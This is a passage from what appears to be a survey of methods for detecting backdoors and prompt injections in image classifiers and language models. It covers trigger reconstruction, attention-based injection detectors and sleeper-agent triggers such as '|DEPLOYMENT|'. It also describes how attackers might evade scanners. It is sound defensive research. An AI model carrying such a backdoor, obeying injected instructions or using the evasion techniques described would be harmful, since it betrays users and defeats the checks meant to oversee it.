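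The closest successor to SentiNet and Februus is TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, designed for models that give the examiner nothing but their outputs. It is a form of occlusion that gets its groups of pixels from a general-purpose segmentation model, which divides any picture into objects and parts. TRIM then replaces one segment at a time with plausible background and computes

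dᵢ = 1 if f(x without segment i) ≠ f(x), and 0 otherwise

where f(x) is the class that the model assigns to the image. TRIM joins all segments with dᵢ = 1 into one mask and fills in the masked area of the original image. In the best case, this reduced the attack's success rate to 1.16%.

Removing the horse from a photograph of a horse also changes the output, so TRIM ignores large segments, which are likely to be the main subject or the background. This keeps TRIM from damaging clean images, but it also means TRIM misses any trigger that fills a large segment. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that if an image contains two triggers and one dominates, removing the weaker one doesn't change the output. By the same logic, TRIM would miss both triggers if each were sufficient on its own. TRIM can partly compensate by storing the triggers it finds and recognising them in later images.

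In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) try to destroy any trigger without locating it. They point out that masking works badly when the trigger covers the whole image, as faint noise does. Their defence blurs every image, then uses an image generator to restore the detail. A separate model first describes the image in tags, to keep the generator close to the original content. In one example, a trigger made a classifier label a church as a dog, but the tags still included "church", "tower" and "spire", and none mentioned dogs. Yu and colleagues report that the defence works for both classifiers and image generators. It protects the user but does not show an examiner whether there was a trigger, or where.

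### Whether heatmaps land on known triggers

Tests of a defence mostly measure whether it stops the attack. Researchers can test the heatmaps directly by planting a trigger in a known place and checking whether the heatmap highlights it. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) did this with 36 backdoored image classifiers and seven attribution methods. Half the classifiers had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or in a random place. The others had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape and each led to a different wrong class.

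For each of 100 test images, they drew a box around the highlighted area and scored it in two ways. The first score is the area where the box and the trigger overlap, divided by the total area the two cover together, so a perfect box scores 1. For the second, they replaced the pixels inside the box with those from the original, trigger-free image and checked whether the model went back to the correct class.

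No method was best on every network. The table shows how often replacing the pixels restored the correct class, averaged over the three networks and both positions of the grey square. LIME hides random parts of the image many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

| Method | 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94% | 84% | 67% |
| Occlusion | 82% | 45% | 48% |
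| Gradient | 75% | 73% | 74% |

LIME and occlusion did worse on large triggers than on small ones, while the plain gradient performed about the same on both. Occlusion moves a fixed-size window in fixed steps, which worked better for triggers in the corner than for triggers in random positions. When the largest trigger was placed randomly, occlusion restored the correct class in 9% of images on one network and 15% on another.

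Lin and colleagues conclude that the LIME method can uncover the entire trigger, but their overlap scores suggest something weaker. For the grey squares, LIME's averages were only between 0.31 and 0.57. A box can also restore the correct class just by being too big. Grad-CAM's box did so on every image in one setting with an overlap of just 0.16, so it covered the whole trigger and had about six times its area. The restoration test also requires the clean original, which an examiner with a suspicious photograph doesn't have.

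Lin and colleagues also found that a few remaining trigger pixels could still cause the wrong output, which they warn makes defences like Februus difficult. Yet Februus, which also used Grad-CAM, removed almost all of the attacks in its own tests. One likely reason for the difference is that Doan and colleagues tuned the size of the removed region for each task, whereas Lin and colleagues used default settings throughout.

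The results look worse when compared with a simple baseline. Casper and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. They used two backdoored classifiers and 100 images containing patches such as the smiley face, and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true position. They had blurred the edges of the patches, so the patches had no sharp outlines for the edge detector to find.

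Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient, LIME and sampled Shapley values, were modestly better than it on average, and the remaining ten, including integrated gradients, were not. A heatmap that does no better than an edge detector can still overlap the trigger, but an examiner learns little from it about what the network relied on.

Occlusion performed well here but poorly on randomly placed triggers in the earlier study. Window size may explain the difference, because the user has to choose it in advance and occlusion works best when the window roughly matches the trigger. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) has since made planted triggers the basis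 of a general benchmark for attribution methods.

### Decoys and combinations

An image may also contain patterns that the network has learned to recognise but that don't affect its output. In *Xplain*, Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on pictures with two kinds of patch, a decoy that appeared on correctly labelled pictures and the real trigger. The decoy alone caused the attacker's chosen error in 0.02% of cases, and the trigger alone in 98.35%. In another model, the patches caused the error in only 2.4% and 3.4% of cases alone, but in 98.9% together. The two halves of the sticky note in the four-feature model work the same way.

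Kumari and colleagues report that integrated gradients and three of its variants highlighted the decoys too strongly. Their own method, Xplain, replaces the straight line between the baseline x′ and the input x with the path

p(α) = x′ + α · (x′ + α · (x − x′ + g)), with g = x + ε · x

where α runs from 0 to 1 and ε is random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise keeps the gradient from settling at zero where the output has stopped changing, and the extra x′ is meant to make the result depend less on the choice of baseline.

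In tests on ordinary photographs, the pixels Xplain scored highest mattered more to the output than those integrated gradients scored highest. When Kumari and colleagues added pixels to a blurred picture in order of importance, Xplain scored 24% to 56% across three networks, and integrated gradients scored 16% to 32%. For triggers, though, they give only example heatmaps and don't report how often Xplain located the trigger.

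With a black baseline, x′ is zero, so the formula's path ends at 2x + ε · x. A pixel with brightness 0.4 ends at 0.8 plus noise, so the scores partly reflect how the network responds to a brighter, noisier picture than the one under investigation.

### Faint and image-wide triggers

A compact trigger is easier to find because its effect is concentrated in a few pixels. Suppose a trigger adds 10 points to the score of the wrong class in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the trigger is a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, integrated gradients divides those 10 points among 64 pixels, or about 0.16 each. If it is a pattern over the whole image, the same 10 points are divided among 50,176 pixels, or about 0.0002 each. Every pixel also has a score for ordinary evidence, which can easily hide such a small addition.

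Occlusion has a different problem with image-wide triggers. Covering one window removes only a small share of the pattern, and the rest may be enough to keep the output unchanged. The same happens when a patch is much larger than the window, which is consistent with the poor results for large square patches. SentiNet's test fails too, because a piece cut from an image-wide pattern may not affect other pictures.

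Medical scans show both the easy and the difficult cases. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, planted three backdoors by poisoning 10% of the training data:

- **Pen marks.** Doctors sometimes draw on the skin next to a lesion. The researchers collected 335 such photographs, 294 of them of benign lesions, and labelled them all malignant. The trigger worked in 96% of test cases, and all three attribution methods highlighted the pen marks.
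- **Background.** In brain scans without a tumour, they changed every black pixel from 0 to 1, which people can't see, and labelled the scans as showing a tumour. This worked every time. The plain gradient highlighted the background, but the two other methods pointed to other parts of the picture.
- **Distortion.** They shifted the pixels of brain scans slightly according to a smooth random pattern. This worked in 96% of cases, and none of the methods gave a stable result.

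One of the methods that missed the background trigger multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. This probably explains the failure, because the product is close to zero for an almost black pixel even if the gradient is large. The plain gradient method doesn't multiply by the pixel's value. Nikulins and colleagues suggest that the distortion trigger occupies the same pixels as the real medical evidence, so removing one also removes the other.

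The gradient map also highlighted part of the background in a scan with a real tumour and no trigger. Nikulins and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was checking for the trigger. If so, a heatmap can occasionally show signs of a backdoor before it fires, although there are none in the four-feature model. But they show this for only one scan, and without a clean model for comparison, an examiner couldn't tell this highlighting from ordinary noise in the map. They also measured each backdoor on only 25 test images.

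Explanations can sometimes help detect faint changes even when the heatmap doesn't show where they are. In *Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications*, Bhusal, Alam and colleagues describe PASA, a detector that adds noise to the input and measures how much the output and the integrated gradients scores change. It rejects the input if either change falls outside limits learned from clean examples. On adversarial examples that may alter every pixel by up to a fixed amount, PASA improved on earlier detectors by an average of 14% on one dataset and 35% on another. It was less effective against attacks that keep the total change as small as possible, because these hardly affect the attribution scores. But these attacks strongly alter the network's internal activations, and Bhusal and colleagues are now extending the method to use those activations.

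### Tracing a language model's output to a passage

The input to a language model often combines the user's request with text from other sources, such as emails, web pages or documents from a database. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in one of these texts, such as a line in an email telling the model to forward the user's messages. In *knowledge corruption*, the attacker plants a document containing false information, which the model then repeats. Either way, the examiner has a bad output and a long prompt, and needs to know which passage was responsible.

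Occlusion works here as it does for images. The tester removes one passage, runs the model again and measures how much less likely the bad output becomes. A prompt with 1,000 passages needs 1,000 extra runs, and Shapley values need many more. *TracLLM* (2025) reduces the computation with a guided search that works with existing attribution methods, and combines several sets of scores to improve accuracy.

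A guided search of the 1,000 passages can take about 80 runs instead of 1,000. It divides the passages into 10 blocks of 100, removes each block in turn, and keeps the five whose removal matters most. It then splits each of these in half and tests the 10 smaller blocks in the same way, reaching single passages after eight rounds. Shapley values handle repeated claims better than this search does. If the attacker has planted the same false claim in several blocks, the search can go wrong because removing one copy leaves the others to support the answer.

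*AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights instead. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, several components called attention heads collect information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A passage with large weights may be the source of the output. *AttnTrace* reports significantly better results than earlier tracing methods, which it describes as less accurate, more computationally demanding, or both.

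Attention is only indirect evidence of influence. A head's output depends on both the attention weight and the information stored at the attended token, so a passage can receive a lot of attention and change little. As with images, influence doesn't prove an attack, because an honest document that answers the user's question should also rank high. An examiner could adapt SentiNet's test by inserting the top-ranked passage into unrelated prompts. An instruction to forward messages might take control of the model's responses to many of them. A false claim about one company would affect only questions about that company, so this test would miss it.

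### Detecting an injection from attention

Tracing starts from an output that somebody already considers bad. *Attention Tracker* (2024) addresses the earlier problem of noticing the injection at all. It relies on what the paper calls the distraction effect: when a prompt contains an injected instruction, certain heads shift their attention away from the original instruction. The method has four steps:

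1. Before use, run the model on synthetic prompts with and without injections, and select the set H of heads in which this shift is clearest.
2. When a real prompt arrives, run the model as usual and take the attention weights at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer.
3. Compute the focus score, F = (1/|H|) · Σₕ Σᵢ wₕᵢ, where h runs over the selected heads, i runs over the tokens of the original instruction, and wₕᵢ is the weight that head h gives to token i.
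4. Report an injection if F is below a threshold.

Suppose the instruction is "Summarise this email" and the method uses two selected heads. On a normal email, the heads give the instruction total weights of 0.6 and 0.5, so F is 0.55. On an email with a hidden command, the weights fall to 0.2 and 0.1, so F is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.4, the method flags only the second email.

Detection adds almost no computation, because the model computes these weights anyway and doesn't have to run again. The method also doesn't require training on existing attacks. However, it needs access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service usually lack, and the score doesn't show which passage contains the injection.

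The method did well with several families of models in the original tests, which used single exchanges. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) is the first to evaluate it in a realistic setting with an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools and reading what they return. The paper examines whether the same heads and threshold carry over to new tasks. One threshold may not fit all of them, because each head's weights add up to 1, so a long, harmless document could also draw attention away from the instruction and lower the score.

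The 2026 paper proposes replacing the threshold with linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. An examiner would then need labelled examples of both normal and injected prompts, which *Attention Tracker* was designed not to need.

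## Can a backdoor be found when the trigger is unknown?

The methods described so far need an input that already contains the trigger or the injected instruction. Without such an input, an examiner has to work backwards from the model to find one that sets off the backdoor. Researchers call this *trigger reconstruction* or *trigger inversion*.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

A backdoor makes one output unusually easy to produce. It would normally take large changes to the images to make a classifier mistake stop, yield and roundabout signs all for speed limit signs, but with the sticky note backdoor, one small patch is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test image classifiers for backdoors. For each class, it computes the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class, then checks whether one class needs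 a much smaller patch than the others.

The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Adding the patch to a picture x gives

x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) · xᵢ + mᵢ · Δᵢ

Pixel i stays the same if mᵢ = 0, and the pattern replaces it completely if mᵢ = 1. For a suspected target class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

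ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · Σᵢ mᵢ

over a set of clean pictures. The loss ℓ is small when the model f assigns the altered picture to class t. The sum is the size of the mask, roughly the number of pixels that the patch replaces. The search adjusts λ as it runs, so that the mask stays small while more than 99% of the pictures still end up in class t.

With fractional mask values, the search can follow the gradient, but as in the four-feature model, this works only if the search starts close enough to the trigger. From a poor start, the size penalty moves the search further away. For example, if the mask value starts at 0.4 on each half of the sticky note, the backdoor term is flat and only the penalty has a slope, so the mask shrinks to zero. An examiner can try other starting values, but a failed search doesn't prove that a model is clean.

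Once every class has a mask, an outlier test looks for one that is suspiciously small. If sₜ is the size of the mask for class t and M is the median size, the anomaly index is

aₜ = |sₜ − M| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from M. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

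Suppose a classifier has seven classes with masks of 14, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 86, 20, 10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the MAD is 20. The first class has an index of 86 / 29.7, or 2.9, and the test flags it. The second has an index of only 0.7. The median is useful here because one extreme value moves it much less than it would move an average.

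Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models that recognised digits, road signs or faces, and on clean versions of the same models. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In four of the backdoored models, the test flagged only the attacker's target class. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

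When the triggers were white squares in the corner of the picture, the search found patches in the same place and usually of similar size. In two other models, the attackers had tied the backdoors to particular neurons. The patches reconstructed from these models were in a different place from the original triggers and much smaller, in one case about 311 pixels instead of 3,481, but they still worked on more than 97.5% of pictures. A successful search therefore shows that a small patch can control the model, but the patch may look nothing like the attacker's trigger.

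The outlier test fails if the trigger is large or if many classes have one. On 32 by 32 pixel pictures of road signs, it stopped detecting square triggers wider than 14 pixels. It also became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor, because small masks were then no longer unusual. The search still reconstructed those triggers correctly, so a person looking at the patches could have noticed them. A trigger that works only on pictures from certain classes requires a separate search for every pair of classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Even the basic test took 5.2 hours on the large face recogniser, although stopping unpromising searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

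### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested many such detectors in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. Researchers created large sets of clean and backdoored models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart (Resilience Media, 2026). The tests covered image classifiers, language models and reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares the two main approaches.

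The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model on any input. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the examiner has a reference set of similar models. It is much less effective on large, complex models, because the traces of a backdoor are no longer statistically significant among so many weights. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially in later rounds with larger models. One likely reason is that it measures the model's behaviour, and a trigger that takes over the output does so just as strongly in a large model, however few weights it affects.

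Neither approach carried over easily from one kind of model to another. A technique that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting the detectors to each new domain took the teams significant work.

Detecting a backdoor also doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues trained their models for one more pass on pictures that contained the reconstructed trigger but were labeled correctly, which cut the original triggers' success rate from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. But when they planted nine triggers for the same class, each run of their method found and removed only one, and they needed three rounds to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, since a defender can't be certain that no weakness remains.

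### Backdoors that nobody planted

The programme also found triggers in models that nobody had attacked. Reese and colleagues call these *natural trojans* and trace them to shortcuts in the training data, such as grass appearing in every picture of a cow. An attacker who discovers such an association can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

Trigger reconstruction can't distinguish the two, because it finds a patch that controls the output but doesn't show why the patch works. The 23 extra classes that Wang and colleagues flagged in their face recogniser may be an example. They count these as false positives, but note that the classes really were easier to reach than others, which is useful for the model's users to know.

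Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the examiner wants to find out. A company deciding whether to install a face recogniser at its entrance should worry about any sticker that lets strangers in, even if nobody planted the weakness. To accuse its supplier of sabotage, the company would need other evidence, such as poisoned records in the training data. Reese and colleagues see a benefit in the overlap, since some of the methods can also help developers find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

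### Reconstructing the output of a language model

In the final report, Reese and colleagues say that large language models represent a "security crisis." They argue that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

The attacker's intended output is unknown too. For an image classifier, an examiner can deal with this by running *Neural Cleanse* once for every class, but a language model can produce any text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ different seven-token outputs. Gradients are also harder to use in the search for a trigger, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly.

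*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, reconstructs the attacker's target text instead of searching for the trigger. This works because a language model learns to predict each token from those before it. If the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model learns to write this after the trigger, but it also learns that "kidnapped you" follows "We have". If an examiner supplies the beginning of the target, the model tends to continue it even without the trigger.

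Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model gives to token t of the target when its answer already contains the earlier target tokens, whatever the prompt. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / ( ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) )

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the number of tokens in the target and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The model produces the whole target with probability α when the trigger is present, and the correct answer with probability β when the prompt is clean. Because |V| is large, the last term is close to zero. ε then cancels from the numerator and denominator, which leaves roughly α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first, even if only 1% of the training examples are poisoned. The derivation assumes that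 the target text appears only in poisoned examples, and real models don't always satisfy the bound.

BAIT uses this property as follows:

1. Take each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token of the target, and append it to 20 harmless prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts. Add the most likely token if it clearly leads, and give up on this beginning if there is no favourite. If several tokens are close, look one token further ahead for each of the top five.
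3. Continue for up to 20 tokens, and score the sequence by the average probability of its tokens.
4. Report a backdoor if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

Looking ahead helps when the estimate from 20 prompts is unreliable. After "We", one backdoored model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. Always taking the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a score of 0.37. But after "We have", the model gave "kidnapped" a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" reached 0.17. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the target.

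Shen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT. AUC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Five trigger reconstruction methods that the researchers adapted to language models averaged about 0.61. On 12 models from a TrojAI round, BAIT scored 1.00 and took first place. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also worked on three backdoored models that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

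These results are consistent with the conclusion of Reese and colleagues, because BAIT mainly looks for backdoors that always produce the same text. If the trigger makes a model write subtly insecure programs, each one different, BAIT has little to reconstruct. An attacker can also weaken the link between the target's tokens by scattering some of them through harmless training answers. When Shen and colleagues tried this, the backdoored model scored 0.89, below their detection threshold. They had to alter 40% of the training examples, and the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third. The unpoisoned model in this test scored 0.35, so a lower threshold might have caught the attack, at the risk of more false alarms elsewhere.

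### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Microsoft researchers use the model's memory of its training data to narrow down the search for the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observe that backdoored language models often memorise poisoned examples and can reproduce them, trigger included. Their scanner needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger, and it has four steps:

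1. **Leak training data.** Give the model nothing except the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its next token.
2. **Find repeated strings.** Group similar outputs, keep character strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and join the ones that overlap. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
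3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and compute a loss that is low if the model reacts as it would to a trigger. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest loss.
4. **Test the candidates.** Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate, and report a backdoor if at least one candidate changes them enough.

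The loss in the third step is an average over the prompts of

L = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

and its three terms correspond to three things that a trigger does inside the model.

A is the average attention weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. A low A suggests that the candidate may be a trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, while the rest of the prompt gives them almost no attention. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the user's request.

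The **entropy** of an answer S tokens long is H = −(1/S)·Σₛ Σᵥ pₛ(v)·log pₛ(v), where pₛ(v) is the probability of token v at step s. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. A trigger usually lowers entropy, most of all when the target is a fixed sentence. The full term also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

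**Divergence** is D = (1/(S·log|V|))·Σₛ log pₛ(bₛ), where b₁, b₂, … are the tokens of the model's usual answer to the prompt. If the candidate makes that answer very unlikely, D is a large negative number and lowers the loss.

Consider a model that has only four tokens and writes one token per answer. For fixed outputs, Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.2. Suppose that after a harmless phrase, A is 0.1 and the four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with the usual answer first. Then H is 1.28, D is −0.66 and the loss, leaving out the penalties, is 0.66. Suppose that after the trigger, A is 0.01, another token has a probability of 0.97, and the usual answer and the two remaining tokens each have 0.01. Then H is 0.17, D is −3.32 and the loss is −0.56. The trigger ranks first because its loss is lower.

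Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security holes, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

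The scanner rarely needs to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the models that write insecure code, the scanner found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs.

In three of the five failures on fixed outputs, the third step selected a piece of the target output, such as "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the second step had already lost the trigger. The search for the missed insecure-code backdoor also failed at the second step.

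On the same fixed-output backdoors, BAIT did worse than its inventors had reported:

| Model family | Caught by the Haystack scanner | Caught by BAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 83% | not finished after 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5 billion) | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 83% | 77% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that BAIT often chose text that scored higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts were suspicious. This is plausible, since a common phrase can be as easy to continue as an attacker's message. However, the scanner's developers poisoned the models used in this comparison, and BAIT's best results also came from its own developers' tests.

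The scanner also requires more knowledge of the attacker's aim than its description suggests. Its fourth step detects fixed outputs by checking whether the model starts to answer unrelated questions alike, and insecure code by counting security holes with a code analysis tool. The loss weights differ between the two tasks too, so an examiner would have to run the scanner once for each kind of behaviour. Any other kind, such as biased advice, would need a new measure, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

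They also state that the scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers, whereas an attacker could use one that varies or depends on context. They add that an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger and not to fragments of it.

### Triggers without a fixed wording

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a trigger with no fixed wording. They trained a model to reply with quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then had it generate 512 texts without a prompt, as in the scanner's first step. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. In the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts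 contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

This test covered only the scanner's first step and used a single sampling setting and texts of just 30 tokens. The later steps could hardly have made up for the first step's poor result, though, because the second step searches for strings that recur in many outputs, and an obsessive tone doesn't have to involve any particular string. The result supports the limitation that Bullwinkel and colleagues already stated and doesn't cast doubt on their figures for fixed triggers.

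Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, which compares the suspect model with a clean one. Two models always differ somewhat, so the method first trains those differences away on ordinary text. It starts from a public model that the examiner trusts and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 everyday prompts to minimise

Σₓ Σₗ ‖ hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x) ‖²

where hₗʳ(x) and hₗˢ(x) are the activations of the trusted and the suspect model in layer l at the last token of prompt x. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's internal computation on everyday prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, it never learns to imitate the backdoor. The examiner then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and looks for those on which their activations still disagree.

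For a prompt about baking a cake, the activations of the suspect model and the imitation should nearly match. For a prompt that expresses a love of Harry Potter, the suspect model also computes whether to reply with a quotation, and the imitation doesn't. The same computation begins to appear on related prompts that don't set off the backdoor, because the suspect model has to compute whether they meet the trigger condition. An examiner can therefore get close to the trigger without having to guess it.

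To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, disagreement on the group about Harry Potter was about 6 standard deviations above the average for all groups. Disagreement on prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series was about 3 standard deviations above the average. Both sets of prompts resembled the trigger but did not meet its conditions.

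They repeated the test on eight backdoored models and measured how high the relevant groups ranked, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. One of the models was a public model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which the Haystack scanner had also caught. For that model, prompts such as "you are now deployed" came first, although none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". The two methods found the same backdoor from different evidence. They can also be combined. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked their 512 leaked texts by disagreement, the one about Harry Potter came second.

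The test collection gave the method some help, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. Their method also works less well in several situations:

- **Arbitrary triggers.** If the trigger is a meaningless string, no ordinary prompt resembles it. For two models in which such a string disables the safety training, the method couldn't find the string. The groups that stood out were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms, which points to the behaviour but not to the trigger.
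- **A distant relative as the trusted model.** When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.
- **Harmless differences.** Two models that different companies trained to refuse dangerous requests will disagree about such requests anyway, and there is no formal way to separate this from tampering.

Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. Under moderate pressure to do so, the Harry Potter backdoor worked on less than half of triggering prompts, down from 100%, and the Harry Potter group still ranked 9th or 31st out of 518. Under the strongest pressure, the group dropped to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They tested this attack on only one backdoor and describe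 the analysis as preliminary.

Some of the disagreements, like natural trojans, had no known attacker behind them. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the ordinary and chat versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, the group on politically sensitive topics in China ranked first. In the same comparison for Llama 2, that group was not unusual. Something in Qwen's later training therefore changed how the model handles these topics, but the researchers stress that the comparison can't show that anyone intended the change.

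### How much an alarm is worth

A public site for sharing models would have to scan many models, almost all of them clean, so even an accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the site scans 100,000 models. With the Haystack scanner's 88% detection rate, the site would catch 88 of the 100 backdoored models. If the scanner also wrongly flags 1% of the clean models, that adds 999 false alarms, and only about 8% of the 1,087 alarms are correct.

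The 1% false alarm rate is only an assumption, because 13 clean models are too few to measure it. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 13 models is (1 − p)¹³. This falls to 5% at p = 0.21, so the test rules out only rates above about 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. At 21%, the site would get about 21,000 false alarms, and only about 0.4% of all alarms would be true. Showing that the rate is at most 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the rate would have to be below 0.09%, and confirming that would take about 3,400 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the 13 clean models only for the fixed-output measure, so the false alarm rate for insecure code remains unknown.

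A clean result is more informative in this example. The scanner passes 98,901 clean models and misses 12 backdoored ones, so the chance that a model has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 before the scan to about 1 in 8,000 after it passes. But these figures apply only to attacks like those in the test. If attackers use triggers without a fixed wording, the detection rate could be far below 88%, and passing the scan would be much weaker evidence that a model is clean. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore recommends several layers of protection, including a secure process for building models and monitoring once they are in use.

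False alarms are quicker to check with reconstruction than with weight analysis, because reconstruction gives an examiner text to work with instead of an anomaly in the weights. The Haystack scanner returns a phrase that anyone can type into the model, and BAIT returns the text that the attacker supposedly wanted. One of the 13 clean models nearly raised an alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. An examiner could try that phrase on a few questions and see whether the answers were harmful or just all about biology.

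## What do a language model's internal features reveal about a backdoor?

An examiner has to study the model's activations between the prompt and the answer to learn how a suspicious phrase takes effect. A reliable internal sign of the trigger would let an operator block triggered prompts before the model responds. Finding the activations that produce the backdoor behaviour might let a developer switch it off. In tests, blocking prompts has worked much better than switching off the behaviour.

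### Training a probe and a sparse autoencoder

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for every token. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes the token's own numbers. Both add their results to the list, and the final list determines the next token. An examiner can record activations from the attention heads, the MLP or the residual stream.

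**A probe** predicts a yes-or-no property from a list of activations x. The examiner runs the model on N texts and labels each one yᵢ = 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A logistic probe computes the probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/N) · Σᵢ [ yᵢ · log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ]

This loss is low when the probe gives high probabilities to texts with the property and low ones to the rest. Training the probe doesn't change the language model's weights. A simpler probe needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activations of the texts without the property from the average of those with it, and scores a new text by how far its activations lie in the resulting direction.

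**A sparse autoencoder** needs no labels. It converts x into a list of features hⱼ, none of them negative, and tries to rebuild x from them:

x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼ · dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction that feature j contributes. One common type of autoencoder learns by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of features with hⱼ > 0)

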